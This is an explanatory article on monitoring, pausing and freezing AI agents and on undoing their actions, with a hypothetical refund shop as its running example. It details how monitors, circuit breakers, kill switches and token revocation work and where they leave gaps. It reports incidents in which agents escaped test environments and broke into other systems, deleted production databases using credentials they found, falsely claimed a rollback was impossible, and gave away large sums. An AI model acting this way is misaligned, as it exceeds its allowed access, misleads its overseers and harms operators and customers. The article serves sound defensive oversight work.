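Asking people less often does not automatically make them more careful. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the 18 actions and sent people only ten, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time, which was no better than the group that was asked about every action. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.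 People who chose "never" for a kind of action were not asked about it again, so the two-thirds figure covers a more permissive set of people.

All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, and better evidence might have helped them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the evidence may also lie outside the proposed action. A $150 refund may look reasonable until the clerk learns that the same customer has had three others that month. If the gate held the payment because of those earlier refunds, the prompt should list them.

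Catching mistakes also depends on how the reviewer's job is set up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with enough expertise to judge the work, and excluding anyone who benefits from approving it. A clerk who earns a bonus for clearing refunds quickly would fail the last condition. The shop would also have to let the queue grow on a busy day instead of expecting faster decisions, and give the clerk the authority to refuse a payment or have the agent paused.

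The same paper suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A clerk who checks 30 refunds an hour handles 240 in an eight-hour shift. The shop could hide five false claims among them each day, or 25 over a working week, and set the payment system to discard any that the clerk approves. If the clerk caught ten of the 25, the estimated detection rate would be 40%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Several weeks of results would narrow that range.

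The planted claims should resemble the agent's real mistakes, since a clerk who spots an obvious forgery may still miss a subtle one. If clerks kept missing the planted claims even with better evidence and a shorter queue, a firm cap in the payment system would protect the shop better than more approvals.

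## What should trigger a pause?

An approval gate deals with one action at a time. To pause the whole agent, an operator needs evidence of a wider fault, such as a worsening error rate, a single forbidden act or an unexplained change in behaviour.

It takes many decisions to establish that an agent's error rate is getting worse. The refund agent makes 144 mistakes on a normal day, so one more wrong refund is almost no evidence of a problem. But it normally commits no forbidden acts, so the shop can pause it the first time it tries to raise its own refund limit. The shop should list such acts in advance and count blocked attempts too, since the agent may find another route next time.

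An unexplained change in behaviour is weaker evidence. If the agent stops asking customers for photographs while its error rate stays at 2%, the reason may be innocent, but somebody still has to find it. In late May 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

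### Where drift comes from

An agent can drift even if its operator changes nothing. At the refund shop, there are four likely causes:

- The AI developer releases a new version of the model, which interprets the refund policy a little differently.
- The inputs change. After Christmas, the agent sees more unwanted gifts and fewer broken kettles.
- Memory accumulates. Notes from thousands of earlier cases begin to influence new ones, including notes that were wrong.
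- A tool changes. The order database starts returning the delivery date instead of the purchase date, so the agent miscounts the days a customer has to return something.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds other sources, such as the documents a system retrieves, feedback from users and the rules about what it should refuse. The operator needs a record of these changes to trace a cause later. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging shifts in the mix of requests, versions of retrieved data, approvals for new instructions and signs that a supplier has switched models. It also recommends an alert when high user satisfaction coincides with more safety breaches, as might happen if a refund agent paid every claim.

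To narrow down the cause, the shop could take a fixed set of old requests whose correct answers it knows and run them through the agent every day with the payment tool disconnected. If mistakes rose on live requests but not on the old ones, the inputs would be the likely cause. If they rose on both, the shop could run the old requests again with an empty memory, then with the previous model.

### A control chart for refunds

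A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits that normal variation should rarely cross. It is used to detect a change in the measurement's pattern that happens at an unknown time. A good rule raises the alarm soon after the change and rarely before it.

Suppose the shop's reviewers check 400 of the agent's decisions a day, chosen at random. At the normal error rate of 2%, they would find 8 mistakes on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance, is the square root of 400 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 2.8. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at 8 + 8.4 = 16.4, goes off at 17 or more mistakes.

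False alarms would occur on about 0.3% of normal days, or roughly once a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, reviewers would find 20 mistakes a day on average, and the count would reach the alarm threshold of 17 on about 79% of days. The chart would miss such a rise on two consecutive days less than 5% of the time. At two minutes per decision and $25 an hour, the checks would cost about $333 a day.

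The same chart is much worse at finding small changes. A rise to 3% would trip the alarm on only about one day in ten. The shop could also add up each week's results. It would expect 56 mistakes in 2,800 decisions and set the limit at 79, which would catch a rise to 3% in nearly three weeks out of four.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every mistake they see, but the tests of human review make that doubtful. If reviewers caught only half, a true error rate of 5% would look like 2.5%, and the count would reach 17 on about one day in 40. The shop should therefore base the limit on the error rate its own reviewers measure when the agent is working normally. If that rate were 1%, the limit would be 10 mistakes, and the count would reach it on a little over half of days once the true error rate rose to 5%.

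The choice of baseline matters too. If the shop compared each month only with the month before, the error rate could rise by a quarter of a point a month and reach 5% within a year without looking unusual. A fixed baseline would reveal the rise, but *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites research suggesting that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn or face changing inputs. The shop could use both comparisons and require a manager's approval to change the fixed baseline.

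### When a pause is worth its cost

Legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses the emergency button on an escalator to show that a stop can fail in two opposite ways. People may not press it when someone is trapped, or they may press it without cause and injure the riders. A pause rule for an agent has to balance the same two errors. The operator should pause when:

probability of a fault × harm expected before the next check > cost of pausing

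Replacing the refund shop's agent with ten people working around the clock costs $6,000 a day. Suppose the next check is a day away and the staff would make about as many mistakes as the agent normally does. The harm is then the loss the fault causes beyond the usual $5,760 a day.

| Error rate if the fault is real | Extra loss in a day | Pause if the probability of a fault is above |
|---|---:|---:|
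| 3% | $2,880 | Never, on cost alone |
| 5% | $8,640 | 69% |
| 10% | $23,040 | 26% |
| 100% | $282,240 | 2% |

If every decision were wrong, the total loss would be $288,000 a day, so even a slight suspicion of such a fault would justify a pause. A confirmed rise in the error rate to 3% would not justify one, because the staff needed to cover for the agent would cost more than its mistakes. In that case, the shop would do better to fix the fault while the agent keeps working, perhaps with a lower limit on each refund.

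The rule depends on the probability that an alarm signals a real fault, which the control chart doesn't directly give. Suppose the error rate is 5% on one day in 100 and normal on the others. Over 10,000 days, the 100 bad days would produce about 79 alarms and the 9,900 normal days about 33. An alarm would mean about a 70% chance of a real fault, barely enough to justify a pause. If bad days were ten times rarer, the chance would be only about 19%.

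In such a close case, the shop should first look at more evidence. Its ten reviewers could check another 400 recent decisions in 80 minutes, for about $333. If they found 17 or more mistakes again, the probability of a fault would rise above 99%. If they found fewer, it would fall to about a third, and the agent could keep running. If the mistake rate had risen to 5%, waiting for the second check would cost the shop about $480.

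By the same calculation, one forbidden act can be enough to justify a pause. Suppose the agent tries to send customer records to an unknown address, and a full leak would do $2 million of harm. The shop should pause even if the agent has only a 0.3% chance of succeeding before the next check. The shop should include harm to customers and strangers in its estimate of harm, or it will pause too late whenever other people bear the loss.

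### Circuit breakers

A shop can't do this arithmetic for every fault in the middle of the night, so it also needs circuit breakers, which can count failures, spending or repeated actions.

AgentValet's *The auto-suspension safeguard* explains that the service, which controls agents' access to other software, suspends an agent after three failed calls in a row. A call fails if, for example, the agent lacks permission or signs the request with the wrong key. Calls waiting for approval don't count as failures, and neither do brief outages if a retry succeeds. Any successful call resets the count to zero. Only a person can resume a suspended agent.

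AgentValet argues that one failure is too few to trigger a pause because networks have brief faults, and that waiting for five or ten would allow too much damage. It gives no data to support its choice of three. If 1% of the refund agent's calls failed at random and it made 7,200 calls a day, three failures in a row would happen about once every 140 days. At a 5% failure rate, they would happen nearly every day. Yet an agent whose calls repeatedly failed twice and then succeeded once would never trip the breaker. A percentage rule like the one AWS suggests would catch that pattern.

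A failure counter also can't detect wrong refunds, because the payment system processes them successfully, but a spending limit might. Suppose the agent normally pays out $6,000 an hour and the breaker trips at $9,000. If a fault made the agent approve every claim and pay out $12,000 an hour, the breaker would stop it after 45 minutes. If the error rate rose to 5%, hourly payments would increase by only $360, so the breaker wouldn't trip and the shop would need the control chart to find the errors.

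Spending on the model also needs a limit. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) repeats a widely shared story about four research agents that ran for eleven days. Two of them exchanged thousands of messages a day, while every health check showed the system working normally. The company reportedly discovered the loop when a bill for $47,000 arrived. The story is second-hand, but it shows how a failure counter can miss a loop. If the cost built up evenly, a $500 daily limit would have stopped the agents in about three hours.

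Hemingway also built a simulated agent that calls a paid tool five times a second and never stops on its own. A limit of 50 steps would stop it in ten seconds. He recommends keeping the off switch somewhere the agent can't change it. In his simplest example, though, the agent keeps running if the switch's setting is missing, so an operator copying the code should reverse that default.

A breaker for repeated actions has to distinguish a loop from ordinary work. The refund agent calls the payment tool all day, so the breaker should look for repeated calls about the same order. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a broader monitor for agents that write software. It checks for ten kinds of behavioural drift, including actions that make no progress, long periods stuck in one phase and departures from the plan. For some of these it blocks the agent,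 and a second model can suggest what to do next. For instance, an agent that tries to submit a fix without testing it may only need to go back a step.

### Warnings before a violation

Error counts and most breakers trigger a pause after something has gone wrong. Some researchers have tried to detect trouble earlier by looking for changes in an agent's permitted actions.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) tests this in a simulation with eight categories of action, one of them forbidden. In the drifting cases, the simulated agents first change how often they take the permitted actions, and only later take the forbidden one too often. One detector counts forbidden actions, and the other compares the whole mix of actions with the expected mix. Both examine 400 decisions per step and raise false alarms in no more than 5% of normal runs. Comparing the whole mix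 gives a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, versus 12 for counting forbidden actions.

The broader detector had an advantage because the researchers built the simulation so that harmless changes came first. A real agent might take a forbidden action without any earlier change. The method is still attractive because software can count types of action without a person judging each one. If the refund agent normally asked for photographs in 30% of cases, it would make 2,160 requests a day. A count of 2,000 would be about four standard deviations below normal, if chance were the only source of variation. But a sale or a faulty batch of kettles could also change the number, so the shop should check for such causes before pausing the agent.

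*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts where an agent's sequence of actions is heading. In the paper's example, an agent reads confidential customer records, saves them to a file and then e-mails a summary that includes the raw data. Each step may look acceptable on its own, so the monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It combines these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

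The researchers ran 40 tasks several times each in a simulated environment, using Claude Sonnet, and recorded 357 runs. They used 285 of these to estimate the probability of moving from each risk level to every other level in one step. These probabilities form a matrix, *P*, and its fifth power, *P*⁵, gives the probability of reaching a violation within five steps. This method assumes that the next risk level depends only on the current one. The researchers tested that assumption and found it imperfect but adequate for their monitor.

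The risk of a violation depended heavily on the task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, and one at the "elevated" level had a 97% chance. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. A single threshold for all tasks would therefore cause too many alarms in some tasks and too few in others.

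On the remaining 72 runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor detected 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. But the test included only 38 violations. The researchers also defined violations largely by which tools and files an agent used, and didn't check whether an e-mail contained confidential data. The monitor uses the same kind of information, so part of its success may come from predicting the researchers' labels.

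False alarms would also be a serious problem at the refund shop. Suppose one request in 1,000 led to a violation, or about seven a day. A monitor with the same accuracy would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 850 harmless requests a day. Pausing the whole agent each time would be impractical. The shop could instead hold only the flagged action for a clerk to review, and pause the agent only if the clerk confirmed a violation.

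### The alarms at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic announced new monitoring in August 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. This monitoring mainly covers the companies' own research, so a shop that runs its refund agent on one of their models would still need its own alarms.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's available reasoning, its tool use and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security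 and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls this an "automatic pause", but in OpenAI's own description, pausing is up to staff. A week later, the company called fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems its "end goal". The two 30-minute periods could also add up to an hour, during which the refund agent would make 300 decisions. If a fault made them all wrong, it would cost $12,000.

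One useful feature of OpenAI's rule is that doubt leads to a pause, so staff don't have to prove that the model is dangerous before they stop it. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop a research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission before producing more output. A monitoring system can send the stop request, so the design allows a pause without human involvement. If Control Room goes down, all requests for output are refused. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores recent permission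 checks to handle the volume of requests.

The 35 seconds start only after someone or something triggers the stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many stops came from false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the system's thresholds are sensible.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and then alerts a human. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

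The two approaches may differ partly because a false alarm does more harm in one case than in the other. If Anthropic's classifier is wrong, the company loses one test task and can run it again. Stopping a large training job by mistake wastes much more, so a short human check first is easier to justify. OpenAI does use automatic pauses where less is at stake. Its monitor for models that work on long tasks follows the whole sequence of actions and, according to OpenAI, can pause a session and alert the user.

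Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's alarms work quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring of such behaviour, so this was probably an easier test than a new incident would be.

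A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a network fault. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

People can also dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An operator could do the same by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having someone else check a sample.

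## How is an agent's account frozen, and what can then be undone?

Once staff accept that an alarm is real, the operator has to cut the agent off from every system it works through. The refund agent has an account in the order database, another in the payment system and a third in the e-mail service. Suppose that at noon on a Tuesday the shop's reviewers find that its latest decisions are all wrong. The shop should then take these steps in order:

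1. Stop new tasks. The website puts incoming requests in a queue instead of sending them to the agent. Five requests arrive every minute, and each one the agent starts is another case for staff to check later.
2. Disable the agent's accounts. This prevents new logins and new tokens. If staff revoked the old tokens first, the harness could use a live account to get replacements.
3. Revoke the keys and tokens the agent already holds. Many of them stay valid after the account behind them is gone.
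4. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs. These can have credentials of their own, so the earlier steps may not touch them.
5. Preserve the logs and memory. Investigators need them, and routine clean-up programs may delete them within days.
6. Hand unfinished work to the fallback. Customers are still waiting, and some payments may be half made.
7. Test that access has ended. Staff may have missed something in the first four steps.

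The order can change in an emergency. If the agent is e-mailing customer records to a stranger, staff should disable the e-mail account first and deal with the half-finished refunds afterwards.

### Details that are easy to miss

Staff should revoke a key at the service that issued it, as Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advises in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*. Deleting the key from the agent's settings leaves it valid for any program that has a copy. Some access also comes from trust between two services. For example, Google's cloud platform can accept tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, according to Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight. An operator that uses this arrangement must also remove the trust setting.

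An agent's unfinished work can be hard to find because some of it may be set to run days later, and another agent may already be handling part of it, according to *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a Help Net Security article from a company that sells software for tracking AI systems. It recommends sorting the work by whether anyone can undo it. A payment on its way to the bank needs attention before a half-written e-mail, which can wait until the afternoon.

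If the freeze comes after the agent sends a refund but before it records the payment, the case looks unpaid, and a clerk who takes over the case will pay the customer twice. The clerk should therefore check the payment system's records instead of relying on the agent's notes.

The logs should show what information the agent had when it made each decision. Help Net Security imagines a lending agent that a bank has since replaced. Two years later, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks why it turned her down. A copy of the agent's final settings wouldn't be enough to explain the decision, because the instructions, data and lending policy may all have changed after her application. For each refund, the shop would need to keep the model version, its instructions, the customer's evidence, the tool calls and the policy in force that day.

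Advice on retiring agents doesn't always suit a pause. Pocknell recommends removing almost every trace of an agent that a company has finished with, but doing this to a paused agent destroys the evidence of what went wrong. Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix gives IT Brew advice that fits a pause better. He suggests deactivating the agent without fully removing it and archiving its prompts, reference documents and rules.

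For the final test, Help Net Security suggests recording when the company disabled the agent's identity and when anything last used it. If the last use came after the identity was disabled, some access survived. A lack of later activity doesn't prove that all access is gone, because a weekly job may not have run yet. Staff should also try each old token on something harmless, such as looking up a test order. The test is especially important because an agent may look for a way around the block.

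### Shared keys and read-only access

Staff can freeze an agent selectively only if it has credentials that nothing else uses. Suppose the refund agent and the shop's checkout use the same payment key. Staff can't revoke the key to stop the refunds without also stopping the shop from taking orders. The payment log won't help them much in working out which program made a payment, since it records the same key for both. In Help Net Security's example, an agent shares a token with two other automated processes set up the year before, and nobody can say which permissions belong to which.

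Greene recommends giving each agent its own key, partly so that a company can see which agent is stuck in a loop and running up charges. He has also used Infisical, a credential manager that gives agents access on demand without showing them the credentials. An operator with such a manager can cut an agent off in one place. Help Net Security prefers short-lived credentials that each allow a single action, so that little is left to revoke.

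An agent that works through an employee's login shares a credential with her. Freezing that login would lock her out as well, and the logs would show any refunds the agent made as hers.

If the agent has separate keys for making payments and reading orders, the shop may not need to freeze everything. When the agent is paying the wrong customers, staff can revoke its payment key and still let it collect the order history and photographs for the clerks who take over. The clerks should probably see that evidence without the agent's recommendation, since whatever is causing its wrong decisions will also affect its advice.

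Some financial firms use this division for outside agents that act for their customers. Citigroup doesn't let such agents log in or make transactions but allows limited read-only access through approved providers, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Charles Schwab, which blocks Meta's Muse, is developing a connection that would let outside agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. The protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to enforce that limit through its own permissions.

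If the fault is a leak, though, the agent needs to lose its read access too.

### The cost of a slow freeze

An operator can estimate what a delay costs:

harm = actions per minute × harmful share × loss per harmful action × minutes to detect, decide and revoke

The refund agent makes five decisions a minute, and each wrong one costs $40. If they are all wrong, the shop loses $200 a minute. The table shows how the losses could add up.

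| Stage | Minutes | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detect the fault | 30 | 150 | $6,000 |
| Decide to freeze the agent | 15 | 75 | $3,000 |
| Disable accounts and revoke keys | 5 | 25 | $1,000 |
| Wait for the last token to expire | 60 | 300 | $12,000 |
| Total | 110 | 550 | $22,000 |

The last and longest delay comes after staff think they have finished, and it depends on which of two common methods a service uses to check tokens. If the service checks each token with the system that issued it, a revocation takes effect at once. If it checks only the expiry time and digital signature contained in the token, the check is faster but can't detect a revocation, so a revoked token with an hour left will keep working for an hour.

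The $12,000 is a worst case, which assumes that something is still running with the token, such as a sub-agent that staff missed. The shop could reduce the risk by having the payment system check before each refund whether the token has been revoked. It could also shorten the token's life to five minutes, which would limit the loss after revocation to 25 refunds, or $1,000. But the agent would then need 288 new tokens a day, and would stop working within five minutes if the system that issues them failed.

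OpenAI's Control Room, which stores permission checks, is a compromise between these methods. At the refund agent's pace, its delay of up to 35 seconds would allow about three more refunds, or $120.

The time to reach a decision is easier to cut, at least in principle. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) argues that a kill switch may be useless at a bank that can't say who is allowed to use it, and that few banks can. If the shop's only authorised manager is asleep and takes 40 minutes to answer the phone, the delay costs $8,000. If the night clerk can freeze the agent without asking and does so by mistake, 200 customers wait 40 minutes longer. The shop should let the clerk freeze the agent but have the manager decide whether to restart it.

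Speed matters much less for a mild fault. If the agent's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, the extra loss is $6 a minute, so the same 110 minutes would cost $660. The shop would have time to check whether the fault is real before freezing anything.

### New controls at US banks

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to see whether their own agents could do something similar. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) describes the changes that followed.

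The banks are limiting how long agents can run, restricting their credentials and managing them through the systems already used for staff identities and access. They are also separating test environments from the systems they use for daily business. Agents are not to have access to passwords or activity records. An agent that could edit its own records could remove evidence an investigator needs.

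The full Reuters report, in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, adds that banks are reviewing kill switches. These would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had started, as in the fourth step of the refund shop's freeze. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials.

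Some banks now limit the amount of work an agent can do as well as the time it can run. The two limits protect against different faults. A four-hour limit would hold the refund agent to 1,200 decisions at its normal pace, or a loss of $48,000 if all were wrong. But if a fault made the agent work ten times faster, the loss could reach $480,000 in the same four hours. A cap of 1,000 refunds would limit the loss to $40,000 at any speed.

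It is hard to tell how many of these measures are in place, because Reuters relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say which banks have adopted which controls. Several of the measures, including the time limits, come from only one source. Four sources described the kill switches, but only as something banks were reviewing. Regulators had been asking about them for months. The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank supervisor, had begun to ask banks whether they had such controls. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reported that most banks still lacked them.

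### Keeping the work going

A bank that stops an agent in the middle of processing payments or screening for fraud may cause a second incident, an interviewee named Meghji told American Banker. Meghji recommended slowing or restricting the system and adding human approval before stopping it completely. One source told Reuters that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

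These jobs need different fallbacks. A loan application can wait in a queue for a day, but fraud detection can't wait because payments keep moving. Without a working check, the bank has to either hold every payment or let some fraud through.

The refund shop's requests can wait, but the queue grows quickly. Three clerks who each decide 30 requests an hour would get through 90 of the 300 that arrive each hour, leaving 1,680 undecided after an eight-hour shift. A simple program could approve any refund below $20 for a customer with no other claim that year. If half the requests qualified, the program and the clerks would together decide 240 an hour, leaving 480 undecided after the shift. The program would pay some false claims, but the shop could estimate their cost beforehand.

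The fallback program also needs its own credentials. If it used the agent's payment key, freezing the agent would stop the fallback too. The shop should test this by running the fallback for an hour with the agent's accounts disabled.

An agent may do work that nobody has listed, as the refund agent did when it corrected misspelt addresses unasked. Bourgault suggests examining an agent's last 60 days of activity, including its contacts with other agents, before switching it off. That is sensible for a planned retirement, but there is no time for it in an emergency, so the operator should list the agent's dependencies while it is working normally.

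### Partial measures for AI developers

The company that trained the model can also restrict an agent, whether or not the operator wants it to. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, contains an early list of ways to do this. It is written for AI developers that discover a dangerous capability or use after releasing a model.

The framework's mildest measures are to block or restrict particular users. A developer can also limit how often people call the model, remove some of its features or prohibit certain uses. The strongest measure is to withdraw the model altogether. The framework draws on how security teams respond to computer intrusions, and under it, developers should prepare these measures in advance.

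Freezing an account works only if the developer controls access to the model, as OpenAI does when customers reach its models over the internet. Once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, its developer has no practical way to restrict it.

A developer's restrictions can also affect many more agents than an operator's freeze. If the developer withdraws a model, every agent built on it stops, including those that were working well, whereas the refund shop's freeze stops only its own agent. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers establish with their customers beforehand that they may take such steps. The risk of a withdrawal gives the shop another reason to have a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model.

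The shop would also have to act itself if the developer withdrew the model, because the agent's accounts and tokens would remain valid. Some harnesses switch automatically to a second model when the first is unavailable, so the agent could carry on with its old permissions and a model that the shop had never tested.

### What the shop can undo

A freeze stops further harm, but the wrong refunds and e-mails remain. Some are much easier to put right than others:

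| What the refund agent did | Can the shop undo it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a delivery address | Yes | Restore the old address from the log |
| Approved a refund that is still waiting to go out | Yes | Cancel the payment |
| Paid a refund to a customer's card | At a cost | Find the mistake and ask for the money back |
| Promised a customer a refund by e-mail | At a cost | Apologise, or honour the promise |
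| Sent customer records to a stranger | No | Warn the customers |

Actions can become harder to undo over time. The shop can correct an address in seconds before the parcel leaves the warehouse, but afterwards it has to pay for a second delivery. A quick freeze therefore leaves fewer mistakes to correct, and more of them are still easy to fix.

Finding mistakes may cost the shop more than it would recover by reversing them. Suppose the agent has run for a day with a 5% error rate and paid 360 wrong refunds. Staff would have to recheck all 7,200 decisions to find them, at a cost of $6,000. If half the customers returned the money, the shop would recover $7,200 and come out only $1,200 ahead. At a 3% error rate, it would recover $4,320 and lose $1,680. It would do better to recheck only the largest refunds.

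### Replit's recoverable database

The database that Replit's coding agent deleted in July 2025 was relatively easy to restore. Fortune (2025) reports that it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin recovered them because Replit kept checkpoints, which are saved copies of earlier states. The recovery took a couple of hours, according to The Stack.

The main obstacle was the agent's false statement that a rollback wouldn't work. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*) that the agent had made this up, and that it now searches Replit's documentation before answering. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the claim. An operator should check the backup system itself to find out what is recoverable, preferably before anything goes wrong.

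Replit also announced that it would separate development databases from production databases, which hold live data, and offer a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably more valuable, because an agent can't delete a live database it can't access.

A rollback can also remove good work. If the refund shop restored Monday night's database at noon on Tuesday, it would correct the agent's entries but lose twelve hours of genuine orders. The Stack argues that companies need tools to undo an agent's specific actions. Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC suggests to IT Brew that agents leave critical changes to conventional scripts. These scripts can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the steps needed to restore it. With such a file, the shop could restore the 40 addresses the agent changed without affecting any orders.

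### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. When its credentials didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to delete the volume, which held the live database.

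Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but no freeze could have been quick enough. Disabling the accounts PocketOS had given the agent might not have helped even before the deletion, because this token wasn't one of them. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. An operator's freeze list should therefore include the credentials an agent can find, as well as those it is meant to use.

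Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the token's wide powers. Crane says Railway gave every token full authority. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the company didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental companies had no booking. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

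Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data by 27 April, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS lost little or no data, but reversing the deletion still took work. The recovered copy would have been missing any bookings that the rental companies made in the meantime, so somebody would have had to add them.

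Eleven days before PocketOS's deletion, a Railway employee told another customer, who had deleted the wrong volume, that the command was immediate and permanent (support thread *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The PocketOS recovery may have taken unusual effort. Either way, an operator shouldn't count on a recovery that its provider hasn't promised.

Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but it did not do this for volumes deleted through the programming interface that the agent used. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the delay now applies to that interface too.

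Rebuilding can be slow even for a large company. According to The Stack, Amazon's coding agent Kiro wiped and recreated a production environment in 2025, and a billing tool for customers in China was unavailable for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to user error and an engineer who had given the agent overly broad permissions.

### Lobstar Wilde's gift

An operator may be unable to reverse a payment that an agent has made. Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik, which sells software for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. Banks can sometimes recall a transfer, but cryptocurrency networks generally have no institution that can reverse a completed payment.

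In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 and told it to make him a million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that strangers then created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent began giving small amounts to people who asked for help online. When one man asked for about $300 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent sent him all of its roughly 52 million tokens, then worth about $441,000.

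The cause was an earlier crash, which prevented the system from saving the important parts of the conversation as it normally would. When Pash restarted the agent, it still had its long-term notes but no record of the large holding. It remembered that it made gifts by buying some tokens and sending them on. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains that the agent checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, so it mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought.

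The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, SolanaFloor reports, probably because there weren't enough buyers for so many at once. The real loss was therefore likely much smaller than $441,000, but nobody could reverse it. A $500 limit on each transfer, enforced by the wallet software, would have prevented the loss.

A freeze should also preserve the agent's memory. If the refund shop ended its agent's processes abruptly, it could lose the record of which refunds the agent had already paid, and the agent might pay them again when it resumed.

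### Adding a delay before the damage

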